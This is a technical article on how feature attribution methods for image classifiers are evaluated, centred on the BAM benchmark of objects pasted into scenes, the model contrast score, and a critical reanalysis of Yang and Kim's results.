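# Testing feature attribution methods with controlled concepts: comparisons between models and between inputs

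## What attribution methods compute and why they are hard to check

A feature attribution method scores each feature of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by its importance to a trained model's output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, a picture of the same size in which brighter pixels have higher scores. People use these maps to check what a classifier relies on. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical case, in which a network learns to detect cancer from X-rays, and some of the X-rays come from a specialised cancer centre that puts a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Because the timestamp correlates with cancer, the network may learn to use it, and a saliency map should reveal this. It will only do so if the attribution method is correct, and different methods often give different maps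 for the same model and image.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compare two methods on a photograph of a cat and a dog. Each method produces a map for the class "tiger cat". Guided backpropagation's map shows fine detail but hardly changes when the class switches to "boxer", the breed of the dog. Grad-CAM's map is a blurry patch that covers only the cat, and the patch moves to the dog when the class switches. Most people would trust Grad-CAM, but they would be guessing that the network's cat score depends only on the cat. The dog might well lower that score. Selvaraju and colleagues do have some outside evidence, because covering patches of the photograph and recording how the score changes gives a map very similar to Grad-CAM's. But covering parts of an image has its own problems, discussed below.

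### Gradients and their repairs

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) represents the network as a function $F$ and its input as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. An attribution assigns each feature $x_i$ a number $a_i$, which is meant to be that feature's contribution to the output $F(x)$. This definition does not specify what "contribution" means, and each method defines it differently.

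The simplest choice is the gradient. Let $S_c(x)$ be the score that a network computes for class $c$ before it turns scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

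$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

A tiny change to a pixel with a large derivative changes the score a lot. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels, which gives one number per pixel.

Gradient maps tend to look noisy, with bright specks all over the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative itself jumps around at small scales. They moved from an image to a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably along the way, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. Their remedy is to make $n$ noisy copies of the image and average the maps:

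$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + z_i), \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked best when judged by eye, and using more than about 50 copies made little further difference.

Averaging over a small neighbourhood does little to fix a second problem, saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where a ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no importance, although only $x$ could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

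Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel, $\nabla S_c(x) \odot x$. In a linear model, the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score. For a deep network, according to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. It does not help with the flat function above, where the gradient is zero and so the product is too. Smilkov and colleagues describe two side effects. A pixel with value 0 can never appear on the map, so if 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background leaves out the ball. A sharp edge in the photograph can also create one in the map, even where the gradient has none.

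Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, does deal with saturation. It needs a reference input $x'$ that stands for "no information", usually a black image, and it accumulates the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the one-variable example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The scores also depend on $x'$. With a black reference, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so its score is zero whatever its role, and this method also misses the black ball.

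### Other ways of going back through the network

A computer finds these gradients by backpropagation, which starts at the class score and works back through the layers to the pixels. On this backward trip a ReLU lets the signal through only if its input on the forward trip was positive. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, adds a second condition: the backward signal must be positive as well. With $A^l$ for the forward value at layer $l$ and $R^{l+1}$ for the signal that arrives from the layer above, the rule is

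$$R^{l} = \mathbb{1}[A^{l} > 0]\;\mathbb{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}.$$

Guided backpropagation blocks signals from neurons that would lower the activation of interest, which makes the visualizations much sharper. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient. They wanted to see which part of an image activates a given neuron, and it is not obvious that the method also explains why the network chose one class over another.

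Grad-CAM stops the backward trip early, at the last convolutional layer. That layer consists of a set of feature maps $A^m$, small grids that each respond to some kind of pattern and still roughly preserve its position in the image. The method first averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of each map, which gives the map a weight, and then adds up the maps with those weights:

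$$\alpha_m^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^m_{uv}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m^c A^m\Big).$$

The grid is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so the patches look blurry when stretched over the photograph. The outer ReLU removes every region that counts against the class. Without it, they report, the maps sometimes highlight more than the desired class. The clean separation of cat and dog is therefore partly due to the ReLU, since the map would not show the dog lowering the cat score even if it did. Multiplying the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map gives a sharper hybrid, Guided Grad-CAM.

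Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, sends back shares of the output instead of a gradient. The output $f(x)$ is the total relevance. Each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed on the forward trip:

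$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of the lower neuron, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection, and $b_j$ is a bias. Apart from what the biases absorb, the total score stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores again sum to the output. Positive scores mean evidence for the class, and negative scores mean evidence against it.

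The fraction becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to a neuron with relevance 1 and no bias, they receive relevance of 30 and −29. Bach and colleagues offer two fixes. One adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator, which loses some relevance. The other distributes relevance separately over positive and negative contributions, with factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that sum to one. The choice of fix and constants changes the map. Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints and acknowledge that several different solutions can satisfy them.

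### Scoring concepts instead of pixels

Each of these methods produces one map per image, so finding out whether stripes matter for zebras in general requires looking through many maps. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which gives a single number for a concept and a class. The user collects images that show the concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random images. The network processes both sets up to some layer $l$, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations. The concept's direction in that layer is the unit vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped group.

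The next step is a derivative along that direction. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$ and $h_c$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $c$. Then

$$S(x) = \nabla h_c\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v$$

is positive if a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of images of the class for which this happens:

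$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}.$$

The score uses only the sign of each derivative. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, explain that the derivatives have no known scale and that saturation affects them as it does pixel gradients, so a high value may accompany a rise in the prediction from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.9 to 0.92. Any set of images, even a random one, yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

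### Why nobody can look up the right answer

For an ordinary network and an ordinary photograph, no one knows which pixels mattered to the network's output. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that there was "no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation of sensitivity maps", so they looked through 200 random images and judged whether the bright pixels lay on the object. They also allowed that the scattered specks in a raw gradient map might mark pixels the network depends on, even if those pixels look random to a person. In that case their smoother map would be less accurate. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a plausible map, which agrees with human judgement, from a faithful one, which describes the model. Plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness because a person and a network can reach the same answer in different ways.

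Kim and colleagues measured how much people learn about a network from looking at attribution maps. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and replaced a different share of the captions with random words for each network. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on pictures without captions, where accuracy would stay high only if the network used the picture itself. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption.

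Fifty workers from an online marketplace then saw integrated gradients and SmoothGrad saliency maps for one of two networks, one trained with captions that were always right and the other with captions that were always random. The workers rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method's maps conveyed the right answer, the other's did not. The experiment cannot distinguish a bad map from a good map that people misread, but either explanation counts against evaluating maps by eye.

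Measuring an attribution map's overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object still assumes that a good network uses the object and ignores the rest, even though the measurement looks more objective. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also marked the leaf underneath. If the network did use the leaf, a test based on boxes would penalise a correct map.

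The underlying problem is that importance has no agreed meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues tried to settle its meaning with axioms such as completeness, but the axioms leave room for disagreement even about very simple functions. For example, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 between a reference input of $(0, 0)$ and an actual input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients, their own method, gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics switches the features on one at a time, averages each feature's effect over both orders, and gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective".

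Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, write that there is still no consensus on what a correct explanation is. They also prove that, for smooth models, any well-behaved method that satisfies three of the common axioms equals gradient times input (with the input measured from the reference) plus a remainder, which is small if the model is close to linear. Two such methods may therefore agree on an image because they share axioms, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

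### Removing features and watching the output

When the correct attribution scores are unknown, a popular test is to remove the pixels with the highest scores, for instance by replacing them with random values, and measure how far the model's score or accuracy drops. The attribution method that causes the steepest drop is judged the best. A reversed version starts from a blurred or blank image, restores the original pixels in order of their attribution scores, and averages the gain in the probability of the class. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) used this version in a large comparison. Neither version needs human annotations.

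The first fault is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. When a few hundred pixels in a photograph are randomised, the score may drop only because the image is unfamiliar to the network. Li and colleagues call this a critical issue, since removing even unimportant pixels can change the score enormously. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would show whether a bad result came from the altered data, a faulty model or a faulty attribution method.

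Retraining the network on the altered images makes them familiar again, but the retrained network is a different model from the one whose predictions needed explaining (Yang and Kim, 2019, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*). Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a model uses only feature $x_1$, and an attribution method correctly gives all the credit to $x_1$. The data also contain a feature $x_2$ that predicts the label equally well. After $x_1$ is removed, the retrained model learns to use $x_2$ instead. Its accuracy is the same as before, so the test rejects the correct attribution.

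Removal tests also assume that there is one set of important features whose loss hurts the model, but Yang and Kim object that there may be several. Consider a function that outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, and an input where both are 1. If we set $x_1$ to 0, the output stays at 1, so $x_1$ appears useless. If we then set $x_2$ to 0 as well, the output falls to 0, so $x_2$ appears to be the sole cause. The two features play identical roles, but as Zhou and colleagues observe, whichever is removed first appears unimportant. A photograph with two dogs could behave the same way if either dog is enough for the class "dog".

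### Relative importance

Nobody knows how much a dog in a picture matters to a given network on an absolute scale, so Yang and Kim test relative importance instead. Whoever builds the training data can arrange for the dog to matter more to one network than to another, or less than whatever else could stand in its place. For example, if every training image of every class contains a grey square, the square doesn't help predict the class, so it should matter less to the network than the scenery it covers. The same is true of a dog added to every image, provided that no dogs appear in the original scenes. If an attribution method gives the dog a higher score than the scenery it hides, that is a false positive. The dog is a better test object than the square because a person who sees a dog highlighted in a saliency map will readily believe that the network used it.

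A tester can also compare attribution scores between two models. For example, two networks can be trained on the same composite images, one to name the pasted object and the other to name the background. The object's pixels should then score higher in the first network than in the second. The second model can also be a copy of the first with randomised weights. In each case, the tester knows beforehand which way the scores should move and checks only whether they move that way.

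This avoids much of the trouble with removal. In the two-network comparison, the test images are of the same kind as the training images, and the networks stay the same whichever attribution method is tested. The comparison also doesn't require assuming that there is a single set of important features or deciding how much attribution a dog should receive. A method that returned a blank map for every image would do very well on a test where unimportant features should get low scores, but it would gain nothing in a comparison between two networks because its maps would not differ.

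The maps are hard to judge by eye even when the direction of the expected difference is known. Yang and Kim show the maps of several methods for one composite image, computed on the object network and on the scene network, and remark that the methods are hard to rank from the pictures alone. They therefore average the scores over the object's pixels and compare the averages across 10,000 images.

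## Building images and models in which a concept's importance is known

In ordinary photographs, objects and scenes are correlated. Zebras usually stand in grassland, so a network that identifies the animal may be relying on the grass. Yang and Kim's framework, Benchmarking Attribution Methods (BAM), removes this correlation by pasting objects into unrelated scenes.

### Making the composite images

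The objects come from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined objects. The scenes come from MiniPlaces, a collection of photographs sorted by type of place. Yang and Kim cut out an object along its outline, rescale it to between a third and a half of the scene's size, and paste it at a random position. They use ten object classes, such as dogs, and ten scene classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They pair every object class with every scene class, and the 100 combinations make up 100,000 images.

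Each image has two correct labels, one for the object and one for the scene. If all combinations are equally common, a dog is as likely to be in a bedroom as in a bamboo forest, so neither label helps predict the other. The PyPI page for *BAM*, the paper's accompanying software and data, lists 90,000 training images and 10,000 validation images. The package also stores a mask of the object's pixels for each validation image, so a tester knows which part of a saliency map covers the object.

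Yang and Kim filtered out scenes that already contained the objects. Real dogs appear in bedrooms more often than in bamboo forests, so if they had kept those scenes, detecting dogs would have helped a network classify the scene.

When Li and colleagues extended the dataset to all 80 object classes of MSCOCO and 100 scene classes, many of the cut-outs were tiny, unrecognisable fragments, presumably because something else in the photograph hid most of the object. They placed every cut-out on a black background, ran an object detector on it, and kept it only if the detector gave the right label with more than 50 per cent confidence. They also discarded any scene in which the detector found an object with that confidence. They then dropped object classes with fewer than 500 usable cut-outs, which left 53 of the 80. The final dataset had about 2.6 million training images, nearly 500 for each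 of the 5,300 combinations of object and scene.

An unrecognisable fragment labelled "dog" can't serve as a dog in the test, because the object network may be unable to classify it, and the fragment may then be no more important to that network than to the scene network. The detector removes these fragments, but it also favours objects that are easy for a network to recognise, so the filtered dataset is somewhat easier than a random selection of intact objects would be.

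### Two networks trained on the same images

Yang and Kim train an object model to name the pasted object in these composites and a scene model to name the background. Both are ResNet50s, a standard convolutional architecture with 50 layers, and both start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yang and Kim then fine-tune them, training all layers further on the composites. They train a third network to name the scenes in photographs without pasted objects, and use it for the test in which an added patch leaves the output unchanged.

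Starting both networks from ImageNet training makes the comparison more demanding. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog classes, so both networks begin with many features that detect dogs, and the scene model may keep some of them even though dogs don't help with its task. An attribution method that shows what a network detects, instead of what its output depends on, could therefore highlight the dog in both networks.

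To check that each network relies on the intended part, Yang and Kim measured accuracy on the full composites, on images with the object removed, and on images with the scene greyed out. Accuracy was about 91 to 95 per cent whenever the part a network needs was present, and fell to about 10 per cent, chance level for ten classes, when it was missing.

The fall to 10 per cent is little evidence of how the networks work, because objects and scenes are independent in this dataset and the scene alone holds no information about which object was there. No classifier could name the missing object more than 10 per cent of the time on average. The low figure does confirm that the object model detected no usable trace of the object after its removal. The high figures are more informative about the networks, since they show that the object alone is enough for the object model and the scene alone is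 enough for the scene model.

Zhou and colleagues raise two objections to checks of this kind. The first, a common objection to removal, is that the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. This is a fair objection to the low accuracies, although those had to be low anyway. It does not apply to the high ones, because a network that still identifies more than nine in ten objects on a grey background is evidently able to process such images.

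Their second objection is that a cut-out leaves an outline, so a scene with a dog-shaped hole still reveals the dog. The object model's low score is reassuring here, because a network that could read such outlines would have scored above 10 per cent. The object model may still use the outline together with the fur and colours inside it, but the outline belongs to the object, so this would not undermine the comparison.

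These figures don't rule out that either network uses the part it doesn't need. For example, a dog could raise the scene model's scores in some images and lower them in others while accuracy barely changes. But training doesn't reward the scene model for using the dog, and the comparison between the two networks only requires that the dog matter less to the scene model than to the object model, which is very likely.

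A grey background is also a less neutral replacement than it looks. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted objects onto grey and onto eight kinds of scenery and tested 20 classifiers trained on ImageNet. For dogs, average accuracy on every kind of scenery was within 2.1 percentage points of that on grey. For airplanes, it was 4 points lower than on grey when the background was clouds and 51 points lower when it was buildings. Those classifiers had not trained on composites like BAM's, so the numbers don't apply directly to BAM. But they suggest that an average over ten object classes can hide large differences between classes, and that accuracy on dogs depends unusually little on the background.

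The later comparison between inputs requires that the object matter less than the particular piece of scenery it hides, which accuracy alone doesn't establish. As further evidence, Yang and Kim use the scene model's confidence, which should rise when the object is removed if the object was covering something useful. In their text, confidence rises in 86.7 per cent of images, but their table appears to give 79.5 per cent for the scene model. The discrepancy matters because the exceptions are about one image in eight by the first figure and one in five by the second. In those images the object may have mattered as much as the scenery behind it, so a correct attribution method could break the rule that the test relies on.

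### Ten scene models with more and more dogs

The object and scene models allow a comparison between two extremes. Yang and Kim also wanted a series of networks in which one object's importance declines step by step. They define a common feature as a meaningful set of pixels that appears in all training images of one or more classes, and its commonality, $k$, as the share of classes in which it appears. They trained ten scene models, pasting a dog into all images of one scene class for the first model, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten.

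The reasoning behind the series is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that the ten scene classes are equally common and that $m$ of them contain the dog, so that $k = m/10$. Someone who sees only the dog can narrow the scene down to $m$ classes, and guesses correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{dog}) = \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{10k}.$$

At $k = 0.1$ the dog alone identifies the scene class with certainty. The probability of identifying the class correctly from the dog falls to 50 per cent at $k = 0.2$, 17 per cent at $k = 0.6$, 14 per cent at $k = 0.7$ and 10 per cent at $k = 1.0$, where the dog gives no information about the class. If a network uses the dog in proportion to the information it gives, the dog's importance should decline smoothly as $k$ increases, with most of the decline at low values of $k$.

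Yang and Kim measure the dog's true importance by how much accuracy falls when it is removed. They report accuracy on bamboo forests with and without the dog for each of the ten networks, and the loss does not decline smoothly as $k$ rises. It stays between roughly 14 and 21 percentage points from $k = 0.1$ to $k = 0.6$, although the dog's value as a clue falls from 100 to 17 per cent over that range. At $k = 0.7$, where that value is only slightly lower, at 14 per cent, the loss drops to about zero, and it stays there for higher $k$.

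The accuracy loss changes in a step, so the series supports a weaker claim than its design suggests. The accuracy figures justify expecting more attribution to the dog in the first six networks than in the last four, but not more at $k = 0.2$ than at $k = 0.5$. The step also affects any test that correlates attributions with the accuracy loss, as Yang and Kim do. An attribution score that fell by the same amount from each network to the next would closely match the intended design, but its correlation with a clean step after $k = 0.6$ would be only 0.85.

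Part of the explanation may be that the design ignores what a missing dog tells the network. PyPI states that the classes without a dog contain no pasted object at all. Every bamboo forest in training has a dog, so as long as some other class has none, an image without a dog is never a bamboo forest:

$$P(\text{bamboo forest} \mid \text{no dog}) = 0 \quad \text{for all } k < 1.$$

If the networks had fully learnt this rule, all nine with $k$ below 1 would misclassify every bamboo forest image after the dog was removed. Removal would be harmless only at $k = 1.0$. The expected curve would then also be a step, but much higher and in a different place.

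Zhou and colleagues argue that Yang and Kim's framework leaves out the possibility that a network uses the absence of a feature. They illustrate this with images that have a watermark at the top for one class and at the bottom for the other. A network can recognise the second class by the lack of a watermark at the top, in which case attribution to the empty top edge is correct.

The networks did not follow the rule strictly. Even the largest loss amounts to only about a fifth of the images, so the bamboo was usually enough. This is unsurprising, because at $k = 0.1$ the dog and the bamboo each identify the class perfectly, and a network may rely on either. Zhou and colleagues add that a network may not use the features that look easy to a person, since networks tend to rely on texture and a bamboo forest has a lot of it. Their own remedy is to change the labels so that only the inserted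 feature predicts them.

The order in which the classes received their dogs could also produce a step. Suppose the network mostly confuses bamboo forests with one similar-looking class. While that class has no dogs, the dog separates the two, and removing it causes mistakes. Once that class has dogs too, the network must learn to separate the two by their scenery, and removing the dog no longer matters. A single series can't show whether this happened. Adding the dog to the classes in a different order would show whether the step moves, and training several networks for each value of $k$ would show how much of the variation between 14 and 21 points is noise. The released package lists only one network per value.

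The package also provides images of dogs in bedrooms for comparing the ten networks, but its accuracy figures are for bamboo forests. At $k = 0.1$, only one class has dogs, and removing the dog lowers accuracy on bamboo forests, so the bedrooms probably had no dogs. A dog in a bedroom would then push the first network towards the wrong answer. The dog's attribution might still be large, but for a different reason from the one that the accuracy figures measure.

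### When accuracy misses reliance

The zero loss from $k = 0.7$ onwards is also weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy changes only when the network's first choice changes. If removing the dog lowers the probability of "bamboo forest" from 0.95 to 0.60, the answer is still correct and the accuracy loss is zero, even though the dog contributed a good deal.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, avoid this by measuring the class score itself. For a visual cue $q$ in an image $x$ that the network assigns to class $c$, they compute

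$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q}),$$

where $z_c$ is the score before conversion into a probability and $x^{\setminus q}$ is the same image without the cue. They treat the network as relying on the cue if $\Delta_q$ exceeds a threshold, whether or not the predicted label changes. They also exclude images in which the removal failed, left conspicuous traces or altered much else in the scene.

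Applying this measure to the ten scene models could show a gradual decline that does not appear in the accuracy figures. The measure would still be incomplete, because removing the dog may change the score very little if the bamboo alone is enough for a high score. But the score would be a better standard for judging attribution methods than accuracy, because most of these methods try to explain the score.

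### Pasted edges

A pasted object differs from a real one in ways that may affect a network's output. The light comes from the wrong direction, and the cut leaves a sharp boundary. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) trained object detectors on pasted images and found that boundaries that look subtle to a person made the detectors substantially worse. Blending the edges into the background improved performance, even when the result still looked wrong to a person.

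*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also pastes MSCOCO objects onto photographs of places, but slightly blurs the edge of each mask so that a network cannot use the cut as a shortcut. Smoothing reduces the problem, but measuring how much remains requires a control image with the same kind of cut and no misleading background.

*Noise or Signal* (2020) studies how much classifiers depend on backgrounds by comparing their accuracy on two sets of images. One set places objects on backgrounds from random classes, and the other places them on backgrounds from other images of the same class. Both sets have pasted edges, so the difference in accuracy reflects the background rather than the pasting.

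In the 2026 test of background pairings, Li also pasted 800 objects back onto their own photographs. A classifier passed if its number of correct answers changed by no more than eight. Of 20 classifiers, 18 passed on the first set of photographs and 14 on a second set, so pasting alone changed the accuracy of some ordinary classifiers by more than one percentage point. The check may understate the effect because it counts only the net change, so new errors can cancel out new correct answers.

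The datasets in Yang and Kim's package include no control of this kind. This is not a very serious problem for the object model and the scene model, because both were trained on composites. Their training images all contain pasted edges, so these edges are not a new kind of input, and their presence alone does not help either network predict the class.

Cut edges from pasting are a greater risk in the ten scene models, because in nine of them some classes have a pasted dog and the others have no pasted object. A cut edge then identifies the class as well as the dog does, so a network could learn to look for any pasted object, whether or not it is a dog. Attribution would still fall on or near the dog's pixels, and a score averaged over that region would barely change, but someone looking at the map would wrongly conclude that the network recognises dogs. Pasting other objects into the dog-free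 classes would remove the ambiguity, since every image would then have a cut edge and only the dog would distinguish the classes.

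## Comparing the same region's attribution in two models

When a dog is pasted into a bedroom image, its pixels are essential to the object model, which classifies objects, and nearly useless to the scene model. The model contrast score (MCS) tests whether an attribution method's saliency maps reflect that difference. It is the average attribution of the dog's pixels in the object model minus their average attribution in the scene model, so a higher score is better.

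### From two saliency maps to one number

Raw attribution scores have different units and ranges from one method to the next. Yang and Kim (2019), in *BIM*, an earlier version of their paper, therefore put every map on a common scale. They average the scores over the colour channels, keep only the positive ones, cap the top 1 per cent and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1. If $e_p$ is the positive score of pixel $p$, $q$ is the 99th percentile of the map, and the lowest score is zero, the rescaled score is

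$$\hat{e}_p = \frac{\min(e_p,\, q)}{q}.$$

The cap limits the effect of the few extreme pixels that gradient maps often contain. Without it, one pixel ten times brighter than any other would reduce the rest of the map to 0.1 or less. The MiniPlaces photographs are 128 by 128 pixels, so the cap sets about 164 pixels in each map to 1.

The next step is to average over the region. The mask $I_c$ has the value 1 on the pixels of concept $c$, here the dog, and 0 elsewhere. The region attribution for model $f$ and image $x$ is

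$$g_c(f, x) = \frac{\sum_p I_{c,p}\,\hat{e}_p(f, x)}{\sum_p I_{c,p}}.$$

Dividing by the number of pixels in the region keeps large dogs from scoring higher just because they are large. Yang and Kim then average over the correctly classified images and subtract:

$$G_c(f, X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} g_c(f, x), \qquad \mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_o, X) - G_c(f_s, X),$$

where $f_o$ is the object model and $f_s$ the scene model. They leave out misclassified images so that a classifier's mistakes don't count against the attribution method.

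Suppose a tiny image has two pixels that show the dog, and the cap is not applied. In the object model, these pixels have raw scores of 6 and 4, and no other pixel scores higher than 6. Dividing by the highest score gives 1.00 and 0.67, so the region attribution is their mean, 0.83. In the scene model, the same pixels have raw scores of 1 and 0, and the highest-scoring bedroom pixel has 5. The scaled scores are 0.2 and 0, so the region attribution is 0.1. The contrast is the difference between the two region attributions, 0.73.

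### Why the score is a difference

A method that always produced a blank map would do well on a test that looked only for low scores in the scene model. Yang and Kim give a second reason for comparing two models, which is that methods use different scales. A region attribution of 0.3 may indicate an important feature for one method and an unimportant one for another.

Subtraction gives an MCS of 0 to the blank map and to any other map that ignores the network, such as the output of an edge detector. A later replication showed that subtraction only partly solves the problem of scales.

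Schrouff and colleagues relate MCS to two axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for attribution methods. The first requires a non-zero attribution for a feature if the actual input differs from the reference input only in that feature and the output differs too. The second requires zero attribution for any feature on which the function does not depend. MCS contrasts these two requirements for a whole concept, treating the object model as dependent on the concept and the scene model as independent of it.

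The parallel is loose because the scene model's output may still depend somewhat on the dog. Yang and Kim compared the scene model's output on each image with and without the object, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The median divergence was about 0.00000008 for images where the prediction stayed the same and 1.0 for those where it changed. About 98 per cent of the correct predictions stayed correct.

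The divergence compares probabilities, so it can be tiny even if the dog considerably shifts the class score, which most methods are used to explain. This happens when the network gives the bedroom a probability of almost exactly 1 with and without the dog. A correct method may therefore give the dog nonzero attribution in the scene model.

Rescaling each map separately also means that MCS compares the dog's importance relative to the rest of the image. Suppose the dog's pixels have a raw score of 2 in both models, while the highest-scoring pixels in the image have 2 in the object model and 10 in the scene model. After rescaling, the dog has 1.0 in the object model and 0.2 in the scene model, which gives an MCS of 0.8 although its raw scores are identical. Comparing relative importance is reasonable, since raw scores also depend on how large a network's outputs are, but a high MCS doesn't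 mean that the dog's raw score is lower in the scene model.

### What a random region would score

Yang and Kim find the chance level by repeating the calculation with a random mask in place of the dog's. Averaged over many images, a random region is about as bright as the whole map, so the chance level is roughly the mean brightness of the object model's maps minus the mean brightness of the scene model's.

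The chance level need not be zero. For example, the object model's map may be bright on a small dog and dark elsewhere, with a mean of 0.1, while the scene model's map is bright across much of the bedroom, with a mean of 0.3. The chance level is then −0.2, so a method with an MCS of 0.1 would be well above chance. Another method with the same MCS might be exactly at chance. Yang and Kim plot the chance level beside each method's score. Subtracting it would make the scores easier to compare.

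### Yang and Kim's results

Over 10,000 composite images, TCAV had the highest score, followed by Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient, which had a low score. In Yang and Kim's example maps, most methods put more emphasis on the dog in the object model than in the scene model, but to very different degrees. Changing the size and position of the objects made little difference to the scores.

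TCAV ranks first, but its result is hard to compare with those of the other methods. Its score is a share of images, and an irrelevant concept should score 0.5, so Schrouff and colleagues set the ideal contrast for the sign-based version at 0.5. With a pixel method, the region's attribution can in principle differ between the two models by as much as 1.

Chance variation between images has little effect on an average over 10,000 images. Each image's contrast lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error is at most 0.01. With ten images, the number in the example command on PyPI, it could be as high as 0.3. Variation between networks is a bigger concern, because the experiment uses only one object model and one scene model and so can't show how much the scores would change if both were retrained from a different random start.

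### The series of ten networks

Yang and Kim also apply the score to the ten scene models in which one to ten scene classes contain dogs. Each network in turn takes the place of the object model, and the network with dogs in every class takes the place of the scene model:

$$\mathrm{MCS}(k) = G_{\text{dog}}(f^{\,k}) - G_{\text{dog}}(f^{\,1.0}).$$

For each method, they correlate these contrasts with the accuracy each network loses on bamboo forests when the dog is missing. TCAV has the highest correlation, closely followed by Grad-CAM. The contrasts of the other methods vary much less from network to network. Guided backpropagation hardly changes, and the edges of the dog stay visible in its maps throughout the series.

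These correlations are weaker evidence than ten data points would suggest. From $k = 0.1$ to $k = 1.0$, the accuracy losses in percentage points are 19, 21, 15, 20, 18, 14, −1, 0, −1 and 2. They form two clusters, and the gap between the clusters accounts for 94 per cent of the variance. The correlations that three imaginary methods would achieve show what this does to the test:

| How the dog's contrast changes with $k$ | Correlation with the accuracy losses |
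|---|---|
| Constant up to $k = 0.6$, then zero | 0.97 |
| Falls by equal steps from $k = 0.1$ to $k = 1.0$ | 0.87 |
| Doubles by equal steps from $k = 0.1$ to $k = 0.6$, then zero | 0.87 |

The last of these methods gives the dog more attribution as the dog becomes less informative, which is the opposite of what the series should reward. Yet it does as well as the method that follows the intended design exactly.

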